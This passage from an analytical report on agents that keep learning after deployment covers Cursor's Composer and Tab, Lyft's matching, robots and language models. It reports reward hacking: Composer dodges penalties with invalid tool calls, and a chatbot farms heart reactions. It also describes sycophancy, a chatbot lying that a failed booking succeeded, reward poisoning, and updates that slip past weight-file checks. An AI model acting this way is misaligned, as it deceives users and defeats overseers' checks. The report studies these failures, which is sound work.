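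Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) go further in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a part of its environment, like a pattern of cells inside a much larger grid, and prove that such an agent always has limited capacity, however large it is. They also describe a setting in which any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This second result depends heavily on their objective, which differs from that of an agent built for a task such as sorting parcels. In their experiments, an agent is scored on how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that has stopped can hardly score well.

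### Why learning can help in a world that stays the same

Continued learning can help even if the environment's rules never change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) distinguishes **tracking**, in which the agent keeps following the best current solution, from **converging**, in which it settles on one.

Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes an experiment with twenty locations in a row, ten black and ten white. An agent wanders at random between neighbouring locations and sometimes looks at the colour. It uses a single adjustable number to predict how likely it is to see black. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.69 on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. A tracking agent, which keeps adjusting its prediction, cut the loss to 0.10 when it looked on 80% of its steps, because an agent that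 has just seen black is probably still among the black locations. When it looked on only 20% of its steps, the lowest loss was 0.45. Very large step sizes, which change the prediction sharply after each look, did worse than the fixed prediction.

Koop also reports a test in Go on a 5 × 5 board. One program started every game with no knowledge and learned during play by simulating games from the current position. It won most of its games against a program that had trained for longer but had settled on a single solution. A small program can apparently do better by learning about the current position than by using its few parameters to cover all positions. Because the program learned from simulated games, the test is not evidence about learning from real outcomes.

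### Retraining on a schedule

Developers can also adapt an agent by retraining it from time to time. Behdin and colleagues object that performance declines between retrainings, and that people may lack the expertise to decide when to retrain in areas such as the exploration of other planets.

How much performance drops depends on how many outcomes arrive between updates. The walking app sends at most one prompt a day, in the evening, so retraining it every night works as well as learning on the spot. Other systems face the same choice 1,000 times a day. Suppose that just after the nightly update, the success rate of such a system's usual action falls from 80% to 20%, while an alternative works 50% of the time. An agent that switches after seven trials gets about 300 more successes that day than one that waits for the next update.

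Cursor and Lyft, the companies behind Behdin and colleagues' main commercial examples, handle so many requests that short delays matter. Many other systems are more like the walking app. Setting a nightly timer also doesn't require expertise about Mars. Behdin and colleagues report only one interval for the pendulum, 30,000 steps, so their experiment cannot show how short the interval needed to be.

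The case against retraining seems strong when outcomes arrive quickly and weak when they arrive slowly.

### Training broad enough to last

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, the idea that neural networks converge towards a shared picture of reality as they grow. If that is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated tasks would encounter little that is new in the real world and should work there without further learning.

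The Gran Turismo agent is a modest success of this kind. Gazi and colleagues point out that its opponents behaved differently from race to race, but it had trained against a varied population of opponents. The physics, controls and goal also stayed the same. They contrast this with health apps, where people differ and the technology changes within a few years.

Behdin and colleagues reply that broad training gives an agent a good start but cannot take it beyond the conditions it saw. That would certainly apply to a hinge stiffer than any in training. But their experiment left out the obvious comparison, an agent trained in advance on every level of friction, with enough memory to work out the current level from how the rod responds. Such an agent might well have kept up. However, no amount of earlier training can supply a fact that did not exist at the time, such as the owner's new job, so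 the agent has to learn that from live experience.

### Memory instead of new parameters

However, an agent can use live experience without changing its parameters. In Koop's experiment, a fixed rule that stored the last colour seen and the time since then could also have predicted well. The tracking agent in effect used its one parameter as a memory, because it had no other memory.

Abel and colleagues treat an agent as a function from its whole history to its next action. Under their definition, a frozen network that reads its own notes can therefore count as a continual learner, provided that the basis contains only policies without such notes. The theory supports adaptation in general, but leaves open whether it should happen in the weights or in the context.

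A single fact seems better kept in the context, where an operator can read and delete it. But TD-Gammon needed hundreds of thousands of games to become strong, and it is hard to see how anyone could write the skill it gained in a page of notes.

### When to leave an agent fixed

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning when a system receives a continuing reward, its performance drops if nobody intervenes, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. This is much more cautious than "never stop learning", because it excludes systems for which periodic retraining is cheap, quick and sufficient.

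Checkers is the clearest case for a fixed policy, because the program has provably solved the game and the rules do not change. Most fixed agents have no such proof, but they may not need one. If any performance within a certain range is acceptable, and the policy stays within it for as long as the agent is in use, further learning adds noise for little gain. (Whether a fixed policy is also safer is a separate dispute.)

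Other agents would benefit from learning but have no usable reward. In a factory test, instruments around a robot vacuum cleaner can score every pass over the floor. In a home, feedback is sporadic at best. An agent with no reward at all cannot learn, but one whose reward is merely late can still learn from changes in its own value estimates. If the reward is missing for long stretches, developers can train a second model to predict it, though Behdin and colleagues concede that the convergence guarantees for this approach do not hold in their more realistic setting.

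Learning from a faulty reward can be worse than not learning. If a robot vacuum's dirt sensor degrades and registers every floor as clean, a vacuum with a fixed policy may clean badly until someone replaces the sensor. A vacuum that learns will also adjust its policy to the false readings, and it will still have that policy after the repair.

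## Products and robots that learn from live use

An online product gets plenty of usable feedback, unlike a vacuum cleaner in a private home. Each time a programmer keeps or rejects a suggested line of code, or a passenger takes or cancels a ride, the company has another outcome to learn from, and it can collect millions in a day. Cursor and the ride-hailing company Lyft have both published accounts of how they use such outcomes to produce new parameters. Robots collect far fewer outcomes, and a person often has to pick up a dropped object before the robot can try again. In recent studies, robots do most of their learning before they start work.

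### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is the coding agent inside Cursor's editor. When a programmer asks for a change, it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Composer does most of its learning before release, in simulated sessions. A simulator can copy the programmer's computer quite well, but the programmer is much harder to copy, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Even the copy of the computer is imperfect. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated session from a real one and behaves differently in the two.

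Cursor therefore adds a second stage of training on live sessions, which runs in a loop:

1. Cursor serves the current version to people who use Auto, the setting in which the editor picks the model for them.
2. The editor records how these users respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
3. Cursor's servers turn the responses into rewards. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.
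4. The training program works out a change to all the weights.
5. The new version runs through a set of automatic tests, because it may have become worse in some unexpected way.
6. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version, and the loop starts again.

All this takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The tests must fit into that time, which rules out long trials with people. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, and the reference solutions change a median of 181 lines of code. Other tests check particular habits, such as whether an agent edits code when the user only asked a question, or how it handles interruptions. A pass shows only that the new version is not clearly worse on the tested tasks.

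The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, as policy-gradient updates require. User responses are noisy, so each update needs a large batch even when the data are fresh, and Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make learning harder still. They also warn that old data can strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. If users of one version prefer shorter explanations, repeated updates on the same records would keep shortening the explanations, even though fresh records might show that users of newer versions already find them too short.

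The loop also depends on quick feedback from users. Composer now gets this feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks in the background, users may check on them only every few hours. Each piece of feedback will then be more informative, because it concerns finished work, but feedback will also be less frequent, which may make a five-hour cycle hard to maintain.

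Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits before, they would now keep about 82. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, and neither is the same thing as correct code, since a programmer who overlooks a bug keeps the edit too. (Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which is a separate problem.)

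Live learning seems to refine Composer rather than be the main source of its ability. Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and it scored 61.3 on CursorBench, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Cursor credits the improvement in the next version, Composer 2.5, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The benchmark scores and the A/B results measure different things and cannot be compared directly, but Cursor still puts a great deal of work into its simulator even though it has billions of live tokens per cycle.

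The tests before each release make Composer gated on the scale of four arrangements.

### Tab: learning when to stay silent

Cursor used the same approach earlier for Tab, its code-completion product. Tab is a much smaller model than Composer because it has to respond almost instantly. Tab predicts the next edit whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At that rate, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covers about 25 to 33 million requests.

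Many of those requests call for no suggestion at all, because the code so far does not reveal what the programmer intends. One way to handle this is a separate filter. According to an analysis of GitHub's Copilot from 2022, that product used a small model with 11 inputs to score each situation, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the Tab model itself, through the reward. In a simplified version of that reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

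0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and Cursor can move that threshold by changing the rewards. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

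The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. That is a real benefit to someone trying to concentrate, but a narrower one than the 28% figure might suggest.

Tab is harder to place on the scale than Composer. Jain describes how Cursor deploys a new version, collects data from it and trains the next one, but does not mention testing the new version before release. Cursor may well do so. If it does not, Tab is effectively ungated, even though the updates happen on a server and not inside the running agent. A bad version that went to every user could then handle tens of millions of requests before the next one replaced it.

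### Lyft: what a driver is worth, minute by minute

Lyft has to decide which driver should pick up which passenger. Always sending the nearest free driver can make a shortage of drivers worse, because the nearest one may be far away and can't serve anyone else during the long trip to the pickup. Each ride also moves a driver to another part of the city, so the matches Lyft makes now affect where drivers will be free in half an hour.

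Every few seconds, Lyft's system collects all waiting passengers and free drivers into a batch. It gives each possible pair a weight and uses a standard optimization method to find the set of pairs with the highest total weight, with at most one passenger per driver. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* how Lyft began to learn these weights during operation. They call the result the first documented ride-hailing system that can learn and improve its matching in real time.

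The system learns the value of a free driver at a given place and time, which is the amount an average driver there will earn over the following hours. In one example, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 and the other $150, so the value of that place and time is the average, $225. The weight of a match between a driver and a rider is roughly the fare plus the value at the destination, minus the value at the driver's current position.

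Suppose the driver in Oakland could take a $45 ride to San Francisco, where a free driver is worth $200, or a $60 ride to a quiet suburb, where a free driver is worth $140. Ignoring trip length and the chance of a cancellation, the first ride has a weight of 45 + 200 − 225 = 20 and the second a weight of 60 + 140 − 225 = −25. The system ranks the San Francisco ride higher despite its lower fare.

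After each match, the system updates the value of the place where the driver was:

new V = V + α (r + γᵈV′ − V)

Here r is the fare, V′ is the value at the destination, and γᵈ, where d is the trip's duration, discounts that value more for longer trips. Apart from the duration, this is the same update a critic makes in an actor-critic method. With a step size of 0.1 and no discount, the trip to San Francisco would raise the value in Oakland from $225 to $227. For a driver who stays idle, r is 0 and the next state comes four seconds later, so the value falls a little. Places where many drivers wait lose value, and matches that would send more drivers there get lower weights.

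Lyft's system calculates each of these values by adding up contributions from map squares, times of day and vehicle types, so a trip from one street corner also changes the values nearby. Azagirre and colleagues considered a neural network too opaque for such an important component, whereas engineers can plot these values on a map and check whether they look sensible. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the values climbed well above those of the previous week and came back down a few days later. This shows that the values responded to the shortage, but not that the matches improved.

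#### Testing by the clock

Lyft used a **switchback experiment** to test whether the new system improved matches, turning it on and off for everyone in a region at once. Giving the system to only half of the users could have biased the comparison, because passengers in the other half would also benefit if it moved drivers to better places.

In a simplified version of the schedule, a random draw decides which hour of each pair uses the new system. The schedule reverses the assignments a week later, so that a Friday evening with the new system can be compared with a Friday evening without it. In practice an hour was too short, because drivers needed two to three hours to spread out differently after the new system came on. The system can send a driver downtown only if a passenger wants to go there. Lyft concluded that it needed blocks of more than four hours, and it discarded the data around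 each switch. Longer blocks meant fewer comparisons per week, so the test ran for a month in 2021 and covered all of Lyft's regions.

With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. That is a matter of cents per ride, since the company handles hundreds of millions of rides a year, but Lyft did not have to spend more on incentives for drivers to move around. Kellogg Insight (2023), a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that drivers' earnings rose correspondingly and that the team had spent more than a year refining the method. An early version did not account for some complications of the market and recommended poor matches in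 a fair number of cases.

The experiment is persuasive evidence that the new system beat the old one, but weaker evidence for learning in operation, because the new system differed in two ways. It took account of where a ride would leave the driver, and it updated its estimates in real time. Behdin and colleagues credit the gains to the second change. But fixed estimates would also have reflected that a driver is usually worth more downtown than in a quiet suburb. Other ride-hailing companies have deployed estimates of that kind and kept them fixed for, say, a week at a time, and Uber describes improving its own matching through periodic retraining. To isolate the benefit of live updates, Lyft would have had to run a third system with the previous week's estimates, and the published results contain no such comparison.

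Lyft's system is nevertheless the clearest ungated case here. The outcome of a match changes the values, and the next batch uses the changed values a few seconds later, with no test in between. The month of trials before the global rollout tested the learning rule in action, but could not test the values it would produce in the following years.

### Robots that practise on real objects

A robot cannot make 400 million attempts a day. It may take most of a minute to pick up an object, and if it knocks the object off the table, it may need a person's help to continue. Recent studies reduce the number of attempts needed by starting with a policy trained on human demonstrations and then improving it on the real robot.

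*Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) tests a way for such a robot to practise with little supervision. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judges whether each attempt succeeded. In one typical six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, or one every 47 seconds. People intervened only when the robot could not restore the scene itself, and the longest stretch without their help lasted 48 minutes. Over five runs and eight manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to human assessors.

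The final success rate was about 70% by the supervising model's scoring, close to the assessors' figure. This is encouraging for efforts to have robots score their own practice, but the averages could be close even if the model misjudged many individual attempts. The policy changed throughout the run, so this robot did learn continuously on real objects, but it did so in a training period, when a failed attempt wasted only time.

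People played a larger part in *Recova* (2026). In its training method, DAgger, the robot tries a task, a person takes over when something goes wrong, and the person's actions are added to the training data. Strictly speaking, this is supervised learning. The four tasks included stacking rings, packing a pencil box and drawing a mahjong tile. Training on the corrections raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. Adding recovery skills, which the robot used after a failure, raised it to 87.5%. These skills helped most with the rings and the pencils, where one misplaced piece can block all the remaining steps.

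On the mahjong task, the researchers tracked four rounds of practice, each with seven or eight attempts followed by an update. People took over in seven of the eight attempts in the first round and in none of the seven in the last. Seven attempts are too few to show that the robot no longer needed help, since a robot that still needed it one time in five would get through seven attempts without it about a fifth of the time. In a later 14-minute session with four stations running at once, the policy completed 22 of 31 attempts, and people had control 11% of the time.

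Human corrections may not be essential. *Learning from Failure* (2026) addresses the problem that a failed attempt does not show what would have worked. Its method uses models trained on videos of people to propose other movements at the point of failure and estimate their results, without trying each one on the robot. Across seven tasks and two kinds of robot, the average success rate rose from 40% to 81% without expert corrections during this phase.

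The best-performing robot stopped learning before it started work. *RL-100* (2025) trains a robot to imitate people, then improves it through reinforcement learning on the real hardware with light human guidance. The robot reached a 100% success rate on eight tasks and then worked in a shopping mall for seven hours without retraining. Seven hours is too short for much wear or seasonal change, so the result does not contradict the case for continued learning. It does show that a robot can learn on real hardware without also learning during real work, and an owner whose robot reaches 100% in training has little reason to let it experiment around shoppers.

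### Large language models

As far as is publicly known in late 2026, the leading general-purpose language models do not change their weights in response to live use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training on human examples and in simulated environments as the prevailing practice, and proposes sending experience from users back to a server that updates the model. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies discard their most valuable data.

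Model size alone does not explain this caution. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, and its weights take up about a terabyte. While training it in simulated sessions, Cursor had to send new weights to computers around the world every few minutes. According to the engineers in the Sequoia Capital interview, many weights stay the same from one step to the next, so the changes fit in a file perhaps 20 times smaller. A company that can do this in training could presumably also send frequent updates to the computers that serve its users.

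Trust is a better explanation. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's AI architect Gabe Goodhart points out that customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model which keeps learning might behave differently for different users. A general chatbot also has a less reliable source of rewards than a code editor, because someone who accepts a code suggestion usually has to live with the result, while a thumbs-up in a chat has no such consequence. Transformer warns that if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

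Developers still rely mostly on notes in the model's context, and *Coasean economics of agent swarms* treats nightly weight updates as a vision for the future. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large as agents that store what they learn from feedback in such notes.

A possible exception is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. When version 4.20 entered public testing in early 2026, Musk promised weekly improvements. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, an article on a vendor's blog, took this as a sign of continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI collects user feedback, trains on it and runs A/B tests before each release, which would make Grok 4.20 gated. Neither source is strong, and the weekly releases could just as well be ordinary retraining on a tight schedule.

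According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk's SpaceXAI has acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. This links Grok more directly to live learning, because the same company now owns both the Composer loop and a leading general-purpose model. It could plausibly try the same loop on Grok, but joint training before a release isn't evidence that it has.

Researchers are also working on ways to update a released model without replacing it. Developers often round a model's weights to a coarse grid before release to save memory. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1. The method in *In-Cell Learning* (2026) moves each weight only within such an interval, say from 0.10 to 0.13, so rounding the weights again gives exactly the file that the developer released. The update is a separate file that an operator can subtract. The updated model answered 78–88%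 of the questions about obscure facts that the released model could not answer.

This method is still research, and it learns facts from text rather than actions from rewards. But it shows that an obvious safeguard, comparing the running model's weights with the certified file, could fail. If an inspector rounded the weights before comparing them, the two might match even though the model now gives different answers.

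### How many lack a gate

| System | What happens between an update and its use | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Automatic tests; release only if they show no significant regression | Gated |
| Tab | Jain describes no test | Ungated, unless Cursor runs a test it has not described |
| Lyft's driver values | Nothing; the next batch uses the new values | Ungated |
| Uber's driver values | Periodic retraining replaces the old values | Retrained |
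| Robots in *Find Something You Can't Do*, *Recova* and *Learning from Failure* | The updates belong to a training period | No learning during real work |
| Robot in *RL-100* | No updates while it works in the mall | Fixed |
| Leading general-purpose language models | No known updates between releases | Fixed until the next release |
| Grok 4.20 | A/B tests, according to Aigazine | Gated, if the report is right |

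Among these civilian systems, only Lyft's clearly lacks a gate, though Tab may lack one too. The health apps that Gazi and colleagues survey can also learn without a gate during a clinical trial, but a trial has an end date and researchers who follow the patients. Azagirre and colleagues write that online reinforcement learning is still mostly limited to games, simulations and relatively low-risk applications, because people find it hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself.

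Lyft also gave the learning rule little to change. The rule adjusts the values that go into the weights of possible matches. The optimization method, the limit of one passenger per driver and the filter for eligible pairs stay as the engineers wrote them. If an update goes wrong, some passengers wait longer and some drivers earn less until later outcomes correct the values.

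## Harm from live trials and misleading rewards

Not every agent can learn from its mistakes with as little harm as Lyft's. A single trial can do irreversible harm, and later outcomes can correct an error only if the agent observes them and the reward scores them properly.

### The price of a random action

In a simulator, such as Sutton and Barto's grid world with the cliff, a failed trial uses only a little computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out in its 2026 introduction to exploration that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world and a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments.

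For an agent that picks at random in a fixed share of its decisions, the expected number of harmful trials is

decisions × exploration rate × share of random picks that do harm

Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day, and in 1% of them it explores by picking at random from ten actions, one of which is harmful. That gives an average of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,000 harmful trials a day. The number doesn't fall once the agent estimates a low reward for the harmful action, because the random picks don't depend on its estimates.

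The designers could cut exploration to 0.01%, which leaves ten harmful trials a day. But every other action then also gets only ten random trials a day. If the service has 1,000 distinct situations, each action gets one random trial per situation every 100 days, and the agent may take years to learn that an action it avoids has become the best one.

Rare harms are worse, because the agent needs many trials to discover them. If an action causes an accident on average once in 10,000 tries, there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 tries produce none, and the action looks safe until the first accident. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated navigation task with few obstacles. Early in training, the agent underestimated the cost of its actions and broke its safety limits. The underestimate mainly caused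 the violations, so a more careful exploration method would not have solved the problem.

Oralytics, a trial for people at risk of dental disease, is a real case with much lower stakes. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt about brushing, and that updated every Sunday. The main trial had 70 participants for 70 days each, or 9,800 decisions. The researchers kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1, partly so that they could later compare sending a prompt with not sending one. With a lower limit of, say, 10%, the agent would send about 980 prompts even if it had learned that they were all useless.

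Too many toothbrushing prompts can annoy people until they ignore the prompts or drop out, and too few deprive them of the treatment. Staff therefore checked the numbers every day. By spring 2024, the learning algorithm had caused no problem in the most serious category. This is encouraging, but a needless reminder to brush one's teeth is among the least harmful errors possible in a live trial.

### Two shortcuts in Composer

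**Reward hacking** means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer did this in two ways during live training.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received the negative reward. They call this deliberate, but the update rule could produce it without any plan. A failed attempt at a hard task makes the actions in that attempt less likely. An invalid call led to no update, so its probability could rise as the alternatives became less likely. Jackson and colleagues do not report how they noticed the problem. They fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the data and scoring them as failures.

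In the other shortcut, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, but code it never wrote could not. Tab's reward can also favour silence by design, but a Composer user has asked for a change. Clarifying questions help when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never began to favour editing again, however rarely Composer edited. The editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. Engineers caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

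### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want working code, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Some reward hacks do seem specific to simulators. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano describes a model that recognises an artificial session and tries tricks there to get a better reward. Users also notice faults that automatic scoring misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares how well models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and in 70% without it.

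The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision with the complaint had worked, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the right one 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for a smaller model's. A simulator that used such a judge for its rewards would often reinforce the wrong answer. (The exact figures deserve some caution, because the automatic check of whether a real problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.)

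However, a written complaint contains far more information than the number that trains an agent. Composer's broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance couldn't affect training because Cursor had discarded those examples. Engineers can also catch cheating in simulators. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature but recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with automated monitoring tools.

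Users are even less help in catching a reward hack if they like it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a model that predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to a message. In a live A/B test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one case, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. The rise in hearts alone would have looked like a clear improvement, but the researchers found the problem by reading the replies.

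*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious case at OpenAI. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made several changes, including adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users in a small A/B test liked it, and the automatic tests looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within about two days of the full release, usage data and internal signals, including user feedback, made the problem clear, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update.

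This partly supports Cursor, because live use exposed a fault that the tests had missed. But the people who noticed it were employees looking for problems. The thumbs data in the reward had probably pushed the model towards flattery, though OpenAI blames the combination of changes.

Users also cannot penalise failures they don't know about. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller would discover the failure at the airport, long after giving the chatbot positive feedback.

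In another setting, 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background information and behaved normally with almost everyone else, so its average behaviour across all users would barely change. The researchers designed these settings to reward bad behaviour, and a small language model simulated most of the users. The results show that training on such feedback can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often this happens.

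Cursor's claim seems right for faults that users see quickly and dislike, such as code that does not run. Users' reactions offer little protection against faults that please them or that they do not notice.

### Choices that hide their own errors

An agent gets no feedback on actions it avoids, so its mistakes can persist even if every reward it receives is accurate. Hiring software, for example, gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed.

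In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled software that sends a patrol to one of two areas each day. An area's chance of getting the patrol equals its share of all recorded crimes, and in the first version of the model only patrols record crime. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to area A and 11% of its visits to area B. A split in proportion to crime would send 48% of patrols to A, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically all of them. B's slightly higher rate produces more records, which bring more patrols and so more records, while too few patrols visit A to record the crimes that would correct the balance.

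The shift in patrols can take a long time, though. In this model, A's record grows roughly in proportion to B's record raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 100 recorded crimes, A still gets about 35% of patrols when B's record has reached 100,000. A larger difference in crime rates would widen the gap in patrols faster.

Ensign and colleagues also consider crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where the patrol goes. With the same two crime rates, their formula gives these results:

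| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Long-run share of patrols in area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

A modest amount of independent data therefore removes most of the error, at least if residents report crime equally well in both areas. Exploration helps in the same way, because a patrol that sometimes goes to a random area collects records there too. But *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) mentions the common belief that exploration makes a recommender worse for its users in the short term, and this belief gives a company a reason to explore little.

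### Choices that change the people

The agent's decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues mathematically described **performative prediction**, in which acting on a forecast changes the outcome being forecast. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains their idea of a stable point, where forecasts match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

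A stable point is not necessarily a good one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted. Staff follow up, the patient stays well, and the forecast looks like a false alarm. Suppose 40% of such patients return if staff don't follow up, and 10% if they do. The hospital follows up whenever the forecast is above 20%, and the model updates slightly after each outcome.

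Above 20%, the follow-ups work and pull the forecast down. Below 20%, the follow-ups stop and more patients return, which pushes it up again. The forecast ends up hovering around 20%. About two-thirds of the patients get a follow-up, and 20% of all patients return. The forecast is correct on average, yet twice as many patients return as would if everyone got a follow-up. (A Q-learning agent could avoid this particular trap, because it keeps separate estimates for following up and not following up.)

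Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate forecasts are always possible in such settings, no matter how the forecasts influence the outcomes, but that accurate forecasts are often undesirable. A system's accuracy after release is therefore weak evidence that it does any good.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), cited in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), found that training recommender systems on data from people who had already seen recommendations made users' behaviour more alike without making the system more useful to them. Results from later simulations are more mixed. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most recommenders concentrated purchases on a small set of items, but only some made shoppers more alike. Using data from online retail and music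 streaming, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues found in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) that heavier use of recommendations may broaden what each person consumes, while overall demand often shifts towards what is already popular.

An agent can also change who its users are. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which people leave a platform and the mix of those who remain shapes later data. Suppose a walking app has 100 owners. Its prompts lead to a walk 60% of the time for half of them and 20% for the other half, an average of 40%. If 25 owners from the second group delete the app, the average rises to about 47%, although the app has not improved for anyone.

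### When someone tampers with the lessons

People may also mislead an agent on purpose, which researchers call **poisoning**. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) reviews studies in which attackers corrupted the rewards, changed the agent's actions before they took effect, or altered how the environment responded. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes corrupted rewards as a significant threat to safety-critical systems.

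The threat is more serious in some environments than in others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can see and change every reward but wants to change as little as possible. In some environments, the total tampering needed to impose a chosen policy shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the agent's experience. In others, it keeps growing in proportion to that experience, even if the learning algorithm has no defences. The paper gives an exact test for telling the two kinds apart when the environment has a particular linear structure. The test also predicted the results well in experiments on more complex environments, but it isn't guaranteed to work for all of them.

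*Attacks against machine learning* (Elie Bursztein, 2018) reports that attackers have tried to contaminate the training data of deployed classifiers, such as spam filters, to shift the line between good and bad in their favour. Others abused the feedback mechanisms. Language models that learn from votes are open to similar attacks. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that one ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change a model's answers for everyone.

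Freezing an agent's parameters protects it from this kind of attack after release, although people can still try to fool it with misleading inputs. An agent that learns in operation is exposed until it stops learning, and an enemy in war would have more opportunity and motive to attack it than a spammer would.

### Missing, late and misplaced rewards

Most faults in a reward signal arise without an attacker. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning only in deployments where the signal exists and can be trusted, and ordinary technical problems can make it missing or unreliable.

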